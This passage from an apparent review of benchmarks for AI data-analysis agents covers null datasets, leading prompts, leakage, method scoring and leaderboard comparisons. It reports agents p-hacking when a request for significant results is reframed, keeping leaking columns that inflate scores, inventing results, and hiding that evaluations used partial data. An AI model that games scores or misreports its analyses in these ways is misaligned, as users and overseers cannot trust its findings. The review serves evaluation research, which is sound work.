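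| Does having children reduce affairs? | 21 | 30 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of others vary with culture and age? | 34 | 32 | 0.84 | Neither |

Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a yes is not well supported for six of the datasets, even though a single run could produce a yes for any of the 11. Relying on one run can therefore be misleading. On five of the six datasets, the agent's average answer was no, which may be correct, so the agent did not necessarily fail on all six.

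The school question is the only one where the average answer was yes and the Overlap check failed. The agent averaged 56 on the real data and 17 on the shuffled data, so it clearly responded to the difference. The check failed because the agent's answers on the real data varied so much, with a standard deviation of 20. The paper labels this combination a positive conclusion that may not be grounded in the data, but here the conclusion was more unstable than ungrounded.

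The mortgage question passed narrowly. Its average was about two standard errors above 50 after 100 runs, and it would have failed with the same average and spread after 25 runs. More runs make the Yes check easier to pass, because with enough of them even an average of 51 would count as reliably above 50. Requiring an average of at least 60, say, would be more informative than relying on statistical significance.

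Neither check can detect a wrong explanation for a real pattern. In the incident table where resolution times rise as technicians leave, the number of laptops also rises, and an agent might blame the laptops every time. Shuffling would break the laptop correlation too, so the agent's answers would change and it would pass both checks.

The researchers found two main mistakes in the runs where the agent answered yes on shuffled data. Sometimes the agent misread a p-value. In the shuffled affairs data, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of those with children had had an affair. The p-value was 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for other factors, which is no evidence of a difference. The agent called it evidence that children make affairs less likely and answered 80. In other runs, it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable result. On the question about children's copying,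 it found no effect of age but answered 70 because behaviour seemed to differ between some locations.

Shuffling every column may make these mistakes look rarer than they are. The affairs data include age and years of marriage, and shuffling both could produce a 22-year-old who has been married for 15 years. An agent that noticed this might answer no because it distrusted the whole table. Shuffling only the outcome column would remove the relationship in question and leave the other columns realistic. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest work on more realistic shuffling as a next step.

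Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is doesn't work well, although it would take much less compute than 200 runs. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the true proportion on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

### Sentences that favour an answer

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for a false finding. An analyst may be unable to identify the truth, or may let something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. A null dataset with a neutral goal mainly tests for the first problem, and adding a sentence that favours one answer tests for the second.

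Liu did this with another 160 samples. The agents analysed each sample three times, once with neutral instructions, once with a sentence saying that earlier research had found a real signal, and once with a sentence saying success was very unlikely. The table shows how often the agents predicted success.

| | Sceptical sentence | Neutral | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
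| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Most of the samples contained a real signal, so these aren't false-positive rates, but the optimistic sentence raised the rate in null samples too. The simulation was also flawed because it reused sequences of returns, and some of Terra's models exploited the repetition. Counting all of those runs against the effect reduces Terra's gap between the optimistic and sceptical sentences from 53 points to 42.

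The agents may have been right to change their verdicts, since a forecaster who learns that earlier research found a signal has good reason to accept weaker new evidence. The danger is that the user will treat the agent's verdict as independent support for the earlier research, when the user's own description of that research may have persuaded the agent.

Leading sentences had much less effect in the experiment by Rewolinski and colleagues. The five kinds of change, which included both leading statements, explained less than 6% of the variation in scores on any dataset. Even for the school question, where scores varied most, this limits the gap between the two statements to about 15 points out of 100. One possible reason is that their prompt required the agent to base its answer on statistical significance, while Liu's left the standard open. The models and datasets also differed, so this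 is only a guess. Adding Liu's leading sentences to Liu's instructions with the 5% rule could test it.

A user can also ask for a particular result outright. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues on *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Two coding agents analysed four published political science datasets with little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results and called this scientific misconduct. But when the researchers described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried one specification after another and inflated the estimates, most of all in studies that left more choices to the analyst. A benchmark that tests only direct requests would not detect this p-hacking.

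Balani and Panda's own experiment tested pressure to promote or criticise results. They gave a language model summaries of four invented studies and asked for a neutral report, an honest one, a brutally critical one, or the strongest case that the results mattered. They ran each combination of study and request 30 times. Pressure to find something important never made the model misreport the larger study with no effect. With a small study that was too weak to settle the question, all 30 responses were wrong, but mostly because they confidently said there was no effect. When asked for brutal criticism, the model cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses.

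The paper attributes nearly all the factual errors to those last two combinations, but they account for only 59 of about 88. Another 21 came from brutal criticism of the small study. The model made no errors about a fourth study, in which response length explained an apparent effect. This study may have been easy to describe correctly because every part of it was marked in the results as having failed the check for response length. An agent working from raw data would have to come up with that check on its own.

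In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey. They asked one to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to show no correlation. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first estimated that symptom scores fall by 0.045 points for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068), while the second reported no evidence of an association.

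The two agents' estimates conflict less than their conclusions do. In the same units, the second agent's interval runs from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was less precise, and the agent reported this uncertainty as an absence of effect. A benchmark that scores only whether an agent answers "association" or "no association" would treat these as opposite findings, so it should also require an estimate and its margin of error.

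### How people compare

People make false discoveries too. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), people explored synthetic datasets using charts, and over 60% of the insights they reported were false. Sarma et al. (2024) contrast this with another study, in which people used charts to carry out specific tasks and about 20% of their answers were wrong. The first study's open request to report any reliable observation may have encouraged people to look at more charts and so find more accidental patterns, though the studies differed in other ways.

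The 60% is the share of reported findings that were false, while the agents' false-positive rates of 16% to 44% in Liu's study are shares of null samples, so comparing them doesn't show that agents are more careful. The closest equivalent for Opus, using the 110 null samples and the 80 with the strongest signal, is 37 false reports out of 96, or 39%. That figure would change with a different mix of samples, and the people in the 2018 study had a different task. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tables and the same goal.

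Rewolinski and colleagues came closer to this with the question of whether darker-skinned footballers get more red cards, which 29 teams of researchers had already analysed. By the paper's scoring, 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agent's runs concluded that they do. The human conclusions were more evenly spread, while the agent's clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no. These results show how much analysts disagree, but they can't show how often analysts are wrong, because nobody knows the true answer.

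In *Odds and insights*, a crowd-sourced experiment with incentives for caution, some ways of displaying uncertainty led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction for multiple comparisons, though people still did worse than a formal statistical correction. Benchmark builders could test whether such displays help agents by adding margins of error to the output of the agents' plotting tools.

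### Adding null datasets to an open-ended benchmark

Datasets with no planted trend are easiest to score when the agent answers one yes-or-no question. An InsightBench agent instead reports fifteen insights of its own choosing, and it can correctly report many facts about a table with no planted trend, such as the number of incidents in each category. The builder should count it as a mistake when the agent claims that two columns are related though the generator filled them independently, or that a quantity is changing though its average stays the same.

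The error rate also depends on whether false claims are counted per insight or per table. If each of fifteen independent insights had a 5% chance of being a false relationship, 54% of null tables would produce at least one. A benchmark should therefore publish both the share of tables with a false claim and the average number of false claims per table. It should also let the agent submit a short or empty report, since an agent that must report fifteen insights has little choice but to describe noise.

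The goal should be worded the same way for tables with a trend and tables without one. InsightBench's goal about the increase in resolution times would be leading if the times in the table stayed level. The builder could test agents on such a table with both that goal and a neutral one to measure how many false claims the leading wording causes.

A benchmark needs more than a handful of null tables. If an agent makes no false claims on 20 of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14% (95% upper limit). Bringing that limit down to 5% takes about 60 null tables with no false claims. Extra tables are easy to make with synthetic data, because the builder only has to set the slope to zero and change the random seed.

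## Judging the method as well as the answer

An agent can report the right finding after a faulty analysis. In the service desk example, where average resolution time rises from 24 hours in January to 52 in June, the agent might drop every incident that was still open when the company exported the table. This removes only a few incidents from the last days of June, so the agent still finds the rise and gets full credit. At a service desk that takes weeks to resolve an incident, the same step would make the latest month look unusually fast, because an incident opened ten days before the export would stay in the analysis only if someone had resolved it within ten days. The agent could then report an improvement that never happened.

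Statisticians call such unfinished cases *censored*. They are common in medicine, where a study may end while many of its patients are still alive. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), which tests agents on medical prediction tasks, reports that 8 of 79 valid submissions handled censored patients incorrectly. Some of the models treated these patients as having died. All eight submissions still beat the simple baseline for their task, and nobody would have found the errors without reading the code. The errors were in individual models that the agents had combined with others, which may have limited their effect.

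*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes pilot runs in which some AI analysts skipped the analysis and either invented their results or repeated published findings from their training data.

### Data leakage

Some faults raise the score. *Data leakage* occurs when a predictive model learns from information that it would not have in actual use. Suppose a service desk wants to predict, as each incident arrives, whether it will take more than two days to resolve. Half of them do. The table has a column for the number of times staff reassigned the incident, but it records the final count, which nobody knows until the incident is closed. An agent tests two rules on 100 past incidents:

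| Rule | Correct on 100 past incidents | Correct on 100 new incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Low-priority incidents will be slow | 65 | 65 |
| Incidents reassigned at least twice will be slow | 90 | 50 |

Every new incident starts with no reassignments, so the second rule predicts that all of them will be fast and is right half the time. A benchmark that ranked agents by accuracy on past incidents would rank the agent with this useless rule higher.

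Leaks can also come from the order of the steps. An analyst should set aside the test rows before any step that learns from the data. If the analyst first uses the whole table to choose the most predictive columns, the test rows have already influenced the model. In an example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), accuracy falls from 93.3% to 51.7% when the columns are chosen using only the training rows. That drop is extreme because data with very many columns contain many chance associations. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) found that the same mistake added an average of 1.9 points out of 100 to ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, across eight datasets. The worst of the five leaks in that study added 2.4 points. Such an increase is easy to miss, but it could change the order of two closely matched agents.

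People make these mistakes too. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's catalogue of 294 papers with documented leakage in 17 fields.

In October 2026, researchers reported on agent-written solutions to 220 data science tasks. According to SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of their paper, most solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation. This was also true of solutions from stronger models and more complex scaffolds. Solutions with leakage tended to have higher measured accuracy, as one would expect if agents keep whatever changes raise their scores. The summaries don't separate serious failures from minor ones, so the finding doesn't show that most solutions were useless.

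*LeakBench* (2026) found the same pattern in agents that build clinical prediction models. The agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed its audit for leaks. On records of 430,731 hospital admissions, agents chose columns such as the length of the patient's stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. Changing an agent's objective didn't help. It selected every leaking column in all ten repeats under both objectives. On data from several hospitals, removing the leak reduced one apparent score from 0.28 to 0.14.

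Stronger models may still avoid some leaks. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built forecasting models and stated how well they expected them to perform. Each target covered 20 days, so neighbouring periods shared many days. An agent that picked its test periods at random would therefore train on periods that overlapped with them. In 26 of the 28 runs where this happened, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the one it achieved. Claude Sonnet made the mistake in 18 of 35 runs on the less prescriptive prompts, Opus in 5 and Fable in none. When the prompt told agents to keep the periods apart, no claim was more than 0.049 too high. A model that avoids one kind of leak can still make other mistakes, so these results don't contradict the October paper.

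### Finding the faults

A hidden test set, kept from the agent, exposes only some leaks. It exposed the leak in the financial study because the agents had divided their own data badly, so their models did worse on data they had never seen. It would not expose the length-of-stay leak if the hidden records included that column, because the model would have the same unfair advantage on them. Someone has to decide which columns would be available when the prediction is made, and that depends on how the hospital works.

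Another way to find leaks is to make a high score impossible without one. For *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), researchers changed 20% or 30% of the labels at random before giving the data to systems that run experiments and write papers about them. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect model will agree with only about 80% of them, so a score of 95% would suggest that the labels had leaked. The AI Scientist v2, one of the systems tested, showed none of the leaks that the researchers had defined in advance. But they found runs in which a system had evaluated its model on only part of the supplied data, or on data it had generated itself, and the finished papers didn't disclose this. They discovered the use of partial data by inspecting the code.

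Reading code takes time, and faults are often hard to see. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tests whether agents can reuse neuroscience data, describes many failures as superficially reasonable. Agents made different mistakes on different attempts and reached correct solutions in different ways, so a reviewer can't just compare each program with a reference solution.

Checklists make it easier to judge a method, but a high average score can hide a fault that invalidates the conclusion. Four smaller models in *LeakBench* passed 67% to 83% of the individual checks, yet all of them used leaking columns. An analysis with such a fault should therefore fail on method, however many other checks it passes.

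A reviewer may also overlook what the agent failed to do. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) points out that if an agent never considers a second hypothesis, its record contains nothing to compare with the first. An agent can also mention a serious limitation in one section of its report and ignore it in the headline finding. A benchmark that gives credit for mentioning limitations should check that the conclusion takes them into account.

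### When sound analyses disagree

There is often more than one right way to analyse a dataset, so it is unfair to mark an analysis as wrong only because it differs from the reference. Of the 29 research teams that analysed the red-card data, 20 found a significant effect of skin colour and 9 did not. The teams had the same data but adjusted for different variables and used different statistical models.

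Bertran and colleagues repeated this kind of study with AI analysts. They used three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of whether AI help changes how long programmers take to finish a task, and American election surveys. The analysts used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate, so analysts couldn't disagree just because they were measuring different things. Each analyst chose how to clean the data, which variables to include and which model to fit.

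Four language models acted as analysts under five sets of instructions. One set was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. The other two told the analyst to look for supporting results, either within normal practice or by openly trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, also audited the full record of each run, including the code and its output. It rejected runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or gave no measure of uncertainty, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%).

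The table gives the percentage of runs that failed the audit.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Told to try analyses until one works | All five instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 48 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19 | 57 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 32 | 28 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29 | 84 | 48 |

Sonnet had the lowest overall failure rate, but it was also the auditor and may have favoured its own way of working. It still rejected nearly half of Sonnet's runs when the instructions encouraged p-hacking. Having people audit a sample of the runs would show how much of Sonnet's advantage is real.

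The approved analyses still disagreed. In the election surveys, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The analysts used different numbers of control variables, types of regression and methods of calculating standard errors, and they combined the survey years differently. Competent analysts can differ on all of these choices, though some of the spread may come from errors that the auditor missed.

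Instructions strongly affected the conclusions. In the election surveys, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher when analysts were most strongly encouraged to find support than when they were told the hypothesis was implausible. In the programming trial, the gap was 66 points. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The choice of model also affected the conclusions, mostly in the red-card data and the programming trial. An audit removes many of the worst analyses, but a user who wants a particular answer can still run an agent repeatedly and keep an approved analysis that gives that answer.

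Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found less disagreement in the estimates. Their two coding agents used about as wide a range of methods as human researchers and produced similar estimates. Giving the agents a prior belief changed their methods but not their estimates or verdicts. However, when the researchers told the agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, one agent went from supporting it in 10% of runs to supporting it in 90%. Its estimates barely changed, so the difference came from how it interpreted them. A benchmark has to check both the statistical model and the verdict to detect this problem and show where it arose.

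The spread of estimates probably differs between the two studies because they used different questions and data. The number of sound answers depends on the task, and a benchmark builder can estimate it by having several analysts do the task independently.

### BLADE's list of defensible decisions

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *BLADE*, built a benchmark this way. They took 12 datasets and research questions from published papers, earlier many-analyst studies and statistics textbooks, and recruited 11 experts with an average of six years' experience. Experts analysed the data independently and recorded three types of decision:

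- **Conceptual variables.** In the red-card study, an analyst might decide to control for a player's physique, since it could affect how referees see him.
- **Transformations.** The analyst has to turn that idea into a column, for instance by calculating body mass index from height and weight.
- **Statistical model.** The analyst chooses a type of model and the variables to put in it.

GPT-4 suggested further decisions, and the experts judged its suggestions and one another's choices. For variables, they agreed with 80% of their colleagues' choices but only 13% of GPT-4's suggestions. For transformations, the figures were 75% and 27%. After discussing the disagreements, they had a list of 536 decisions, which includes several defensible approaches to each question.

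An agent submits a list of variables, a function that prepares the data and a function that fits the model. GPT-4o compares the agent's variables with the experts' by meaning, so "player physicality" can match "how physically imposing the player is".

Transformations need a different method because two programs can carry out the same steps in different orders. GPT-4o splits the agent's code into single steps, and the benchmark arranges these in a graph that shows which columns each step uses and produces. The order of two steps doesn't affect the graph if neither depends on the other. An agent gets credit if its columns contain the same values as an expert's, or if its steps form roughly the same graph. It also gets partial credit for a correct intermediate column, even if a later step is wrong.

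To score the model, GPT-4o describes the agent's code and compares that description with the experts' descriptions. Two of the paper's authors checked a sample of 615 outputs from the scoring system and found that 97% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 92% of its comparisons were correct. If the errors are independent, both steps are right about 89% of the time, which is accurate enough for comparing averages but not for judging a single analysis.

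The score combines precision, the share of an agent's decisions that are on the list, with coverage, the share of the list that the agent finds over ten runs. The best agent, built on GPT-4o, scored 44.8 out of 100. Coverage of statistical models was below 13% for every language model tested, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the language models tended to produce basic analyses with little variety. All of these language models date from 2024 or earlier.

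Coverage helps show whether an agent knows the range of reasonable approaches, but it can penalise a reliable agent. Suppose the list has six defensible models for a question and an agent chooses the same one every time. Its precision is 100% and its coverage is 17%, so its F1 score for that type of decision is 29%. That agent might still suit a user who needs one sound analysis.

BLADE also doesn't score how agents interpret their results. An agent could fit a defensible model, draw the opposite conclusion to the one the model supports, and lose no marks.

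### P-Bench's reference analyses

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on that last step. Its benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 hypothesis tests from economics papers, cancer studies and biostatistics teaching materials. The agent receives a question, a dataset and a description of the data, and must return a statistical method, a p-value and a decision on whether to reject the null hypothesis. The question doesn't specify a method. The tasks use 17 kinds of method, and no kind accounts for more than 19% of the tasks, so an agent can't do well by always using the same test.

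One task is to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few extreme values make the relationship look highly significant in a linear regression. A test based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, finds no significant association. GPT-5.4 noticed the extreme values but used linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery. Its code ran correctly, so a check for programming errors would have found nothing wrong.

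To make the answer key, the researchers ran the original analysis code or rebuilt the analysis from the published description, then recorded the result. Experts checked every task. The paper's formal definition of the key contains only the p-value and the yes-or-no decision, although a caption also lists the method. The p-value is far harder to guess than the decision, and it indirectly checks the method, since an agent that chooses an unsuitable test will often get a quite different value.

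Miao and colleagues use a similar comparison to train their own agent, Fisher-R1. They convert each p-value to a z-score, the number of standard errors from zero that would give that p-value in a two-sided normal test, and cap it at 5. The p-value part of the reward is

*r* = exp(−|*z*<sub>agent</sub> − *z*<sub>reference</sub>|)

If the reference p-value is 0.04, an agent that reports 0.06 gets 0.84, while one that reports 0.0001 gets only 0.16. Only the second agent would reach the same decision as the reference at the usual 5% threshold, but the first scores much higher because the p-value counts for 90% of the reward and the conclusion for 10%. This is sensible, because 0.04 and 0.06 represent nearly the same strength of evidence.

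After training on synthetic tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version of Fisher-R1 had an average success rate on P-Bench 21% higher, in relative terms, than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and it also outperformed GPT-5.4. The improvement could reflect better statistical judgment, but Fisher-R1 may also have learned which test is conventional in textbooks or journals. A benchmark with one reference analysis per task can't distinguish between these explanations. If the red-card study were a task with "significant" as the reference answer, nine of the 29 research teams would have failed.

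### Whether to score the method

Laradji and colleagues scored only the findings in Capture the Flag. This let them compare an agent that read rows and summaries with one that wrote code to answer its own questions. A list of approved coding decisions would not have applied to the first agent. Gu and colleagues argue that the intermediate decisions are also critical to assess, and Miao and colleagues argue that a precise p-value from the wrong method can support a false conclusion. Scoring only the findings suits someone who wants to know whether an agent notices odd sales figures, since they can check the figures afterwards. But someone who intends to act on a p-value usually can't check it without redoing the analysis, so judging the method as well suits them better.

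| What the benchmark scores | Expert labour | An unusual but valid method | A right answer from a bad method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding alone | Little beyond the reference list | Full credit if it leads to a listed finding | Full credit |
| Decisions on an expert list, as in BLADE | High: 11 experts for 12 datasets | Loses marks unless the experts thought of it or approved it | Loses marks for the bad decisions |
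| A reference p-value and decision, as in P-Bench | Experts check each task once | Loses marks if its p-value differs | Usually loses marks |
| An audit of the full record, as in Bertran and colleagues | Low with an AI auditor, high with people | Depends on the auditor | Loses marks if the auditor spots the fault |

When a benchmark scores the finding alone, using many tasks reduces the effect of luck. An agent that guesses may be right on one task but won't be right on a hundred. This makes a large benchmark with simple scoring more attractive than a small one with careful scoring. Adding tasks doesn't correct for leakage or memorised results, however, because these raise the score on task after task.

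With synthetic data, a builder can often expose a bad method without judging it directly. To catch agents that drop open incidents, the builder could generate a table in which incidents take several weeks to resolve and the average resolution time never changes. An agent that drops the open incidents would report that the service desk is getting faster. Any valid method would pass, including one that no expert had thought of. The builder has to anticipate the fault, but only needs to do it once.

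There is no such control with real data, so someone has to examine the analysis. Fa and Culjak propose that an agent should accompany every claim with its best attempt to prove that claim wrong. A benchmark could adopt this by asking the agent for one check that would have changed its conclusion if the check's result had been different. In the tumour task, the agent could repeat the regression without the extreme values. A reviewer could judge that check much faster than the whole analysis, and an agent with an unusual method would have a chance to defend it.

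## How scores have changed and what can be compared

By late 2026, the best models correctly answer almost every question on some data-analysis benchmarks. They do less well when they must get the same question right on every attempt, or decide for themselves what to look for. Comparing percentages from different benchmarks doesn't show how much harder one kind of task is than another. Two scores on the same benchmark can also come from quite different tests.

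### Closed questions

Plotly, which sells analysis software, has its own 43-question test. Its *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis*, from November 2026, covers 71 models released since September 2024. Plotly ran the older models with the same scaffold and grading as the new ones, so their scores are unusually easy to compare.

An A requires 39 correct answers out of 43. GPT-5.6 Sol was the first model to earn an A, in July 2026. Of the 34 models released that autumn, 20 earned one. By 13 November, four models had answered all 43 questions correctly: Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

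The change was more gradual than the grades make it look. GPT-5.2 had already scored 37 in December 2025, and two open-weight models released in the same summer as GPT-5.6 Sol got only one fewer question right than it did. The bigger change is that many models now reach this level, some of them very cheaply. GPT-6 Luna beats GPT-5's score at about a thirty-sixth of the cost.

Plotly also gives OpenAI's results by type of question:

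| Model | Released | Analytics (of 20) | Ambiguous (of 5) | Impossible (of 5) | Data quality (of 3) | Statistics traps (of 5) | Hidden needles (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 13 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

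GPT-5 could already do nearly all the ordinary analytics questions. Seven of the eight points gained since then came from data quality, statistics traps and hidden needles, which together make up only 13 questions, a small sample for judging whether models now handle such problems reliably. The exam also can't rank the models with perfect scores. A model that gets 5% of questions like the exam's wrong would still have an 11% chance of passing all 43. Plotly has little reason to favour one AI company because its products work with any model, but it benefits when customers believe that models are good at analysis.

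A stricter test gives lower scores. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes 80 private questions about spreadsheets and documents, such as government reports on healthcare spending. Each model attempts every question five times in the same scaffold, and the main score counts only the questions it gets right all five times. When the benchmark launched in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 54%. By early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* page listed GPT-6.2 Astra first with 62.5%, which means it got seven more questions right all five times than Opus 5 had at launch.

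Other models lead on other measures. Inkling 2 Small has the highest average over single attempts, at 71.3%, and Inkling 2 Mini solves the most questions at least once, at 91.3%. The main score matters most to a user who can't check the answers, while a user who can quickly recognise a correct answer might prefer Inkling 2 Mini.

The launch results also show that failures are concentrated in certain questions. GPT-5.5 was right on 66% of attempts. If it had the same 66% chance on every attempt at every question, it would get only 13% of the questions right five times in a row, but it got 50%. It must therefore get some questions right almost every time and others hardly ever, so asking again will often produce another wrong answer. In 57% of the 1,567 failed attempts that Artificial Analysis classified, the agent had committed early to a wrong source or interpretation.

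On DABstep, the best agent that Egg and colleagues tested in June 2025 solved 14.55% of the hard tasks. Wizwand's *data analysis* page, which collects published results, lists a later agent, DS-STAR, at 45.24%. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced a new agent in first place in *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist*. According to daily.dev's summary, a large model first works through representative tasks and writes a library of reusable functions, which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then uses to answer the questions.

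This is a sensible design for a payments company whose analysts keep answering similar questions. But much of the work happens before the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well Haiku 4.5 would handle an unfamiliar dataset. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* has a validated list, for which the organisers checked that high-ranking entries used a novel approach with data-analysis agents. They have closed that list while they prepare a second version of the benchmark. The unvalidated list is still open, so a new entry can top it without that check.

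### Working on a full desktop

Most benchmarks let the agent run code directly. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) instead gives agents an Ubuntu desktop with a code editor, notebooks, a terminal and a web browser. The agents see screenshots, sometimes with a text description of the windows and buttons, and control the mouse and keyboard. One of the 275 tasks is to calculate an efficiency ratio for mobile phones from their battery power, talk time and weight, chart its average for each group of phones, and name the best group. A program checks the files the agent leaves behind, and for about 10% of tasks a language model also judges the chart.

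Three people with relevant training completed 85.1% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.7%, followed by GPT-5 with 29.8%, and no open-source agent completed more than 1%. Between 97% and 98% of the open-source agents' failures came from misreading or mishandling the screen, and many never managed to open or control the terminal. Stronger agents got further before making mistakes in the terminal, the code or the reasoning.

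The limit of 15 actions per task doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Raising it to 50 only increased GPT-4o's success rate from 24.5% to 25.8%. Telling GPT-4o to prefer the terminal hardly helped either.

These results measure computer use as well as analysis, so a low score doesn't show that a model analyses data badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 9.2% of the tasks and its successor completed 56.7%, but these scores are dated because several stronger models have appeared since.

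### Open tasks

In *Unsatz* (2026), agents try to make scientific discoveries without being given the form of the answer. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while none of the other seven agents solved more than 24. The agents running on DeepSeek and Kimi solved about a third as many problems as GPT-6 Astra, although they used nearly as much of their budgets (about 90%).

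Scores on DiscoveryBench are still low, although the published results come from older models. *Agentics 2.0* (Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse, March 2026) reported a score of 37.27 out of 100, compared with the previous best of 33.7 on the leaderboard of AstaBench, a suite of tests for research agents. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the new one covers 186 of the problems and leaves out one whole problem set. However, the leaderboard's standard agent, when rerun on the same selection, scored about the same as on the leaderboard, which suggests that the omissions made little difference.

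One of the agents tested on DiscoveryBench extracted evidence straight from the tables without fitting any statistical models. It matched the other agents on five groups of tasks, including one whose files have just two rows and two columns each. It solved none of the problems in three groups with roughly 9,000 to 13,000 rows. An average DiscoveryBench score therefore combines tasks that need statistical work with some that an agent can solve by reading a small table.

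### Comparing two InsightBench papers

The later results on InsightBench appear to show rapid progress. In November 2025, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DataSage*, reported an insight-level score of 0.353 for their agent. In April 2026, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DataSTORM*, reported 0.619. Both papers used all 100 datasets and both claimed the best result so far, but much else had changed:

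| | DataSage | DataSTORM |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Judge | G-Eval | GPT-4o, with Qwen3-30B as a second judge |
| How the agent chooses questions | Three analyst roles propose them and a judge picks the best | A planner proposes them and develops a central thesis |
| Amount of exploration | Six rounds of questions | Up to 22 questions |
| AgentPoirot's score | 0.328 | 0.471 (0.499 with Qwen3-30B) |
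| New agent's score | 0.353 | 0.619 (0.693 with Qwen3-30B) |

Both papers ran AgentPoirot, so its scores can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gap between the new agents came from different test conditions. DataSTORM scored 0.266 higher than DataSage. AgentPoirot's score rose by 0.143 between the two papers, although its design was supposedly the same. If the new conditions raised every agent's score equally, DataSTORM's real advantage over DataSage would be 0.123.

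That assumption may be wrong, because GPT-5 may benefit more from DataSTORM's elaborate scaffold than from AgentPoirot's simpler one. DataSTORM's advantage would then be smaller with GPT-4o. DataSTORM can also ask 22 questions, while AgentPoirot normally asks 15, and longer reports tend to score higher on insight recall. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) reduces this effect of length by fixing its agent's output at 12 insights and matching the length of its summaries to AgentPoirot's.

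Even the same agent running on the same model can get very different scores in different papers. AgentPoirot with GPT-4o scored 0.60 in the original InsightBench paper and 0.328 in *DataSage*. The change of judge may explain part of the difference, but switching from Llama 3 to GPT-4o as the judge lowered AgentPoirot's score by only 0.04 in the original paper's ten-dataset comparison. The rating prompt, the version of GPT-4o or the scaffold's settings may also have contributed.

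Liu, Jiang and colleagues dropped the Llama 3 judge because it nearly always gave 7 out of 10, a number apparently copied from an example in the prompt. The judge can't have behaved that way in the original experiments, where average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.60 depending on the model and the goal, so using a judge with the same name evidently doesn't guarantee the same scoring.

How a paper describes an improvement can also cause confusion. The abstract of *DataSTORM* reports a 19.4% relative improvement over AgentPoirot, but the increase from 49.9 to 69.3 is 19.4 percentage points, which is a relative improvement of 39%.

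A perfect score may not be attainable. Liu, Jiang and colleagues examined 20 reference insights that DataSTORM had matched poorly and blamed 45% of the misses on errors in the benchmark, such as an insight about printers for a table that doesn't mention printers. Because they sampled only poorly matched insights, the error rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower.

### Other reasons why scores differ

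Some changes turn InsightBench into a different test. *CIPHER* (2026) gives the agent the exploratory questions stored with each dataset, so the agent no longer has to decide what to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 gives a yes-or-no judgement on whether the agent found each reference insight, and the score is the number found divided by a total of 428. In the original InsightBench, Sahu and colleagues counted 475 insights and averaged graded ratings within each dataset. A score of 0.60 in *CIPHER* would mean that the agent found 60% of the insights, but in the original it could mean that every insight had a mediocre match.

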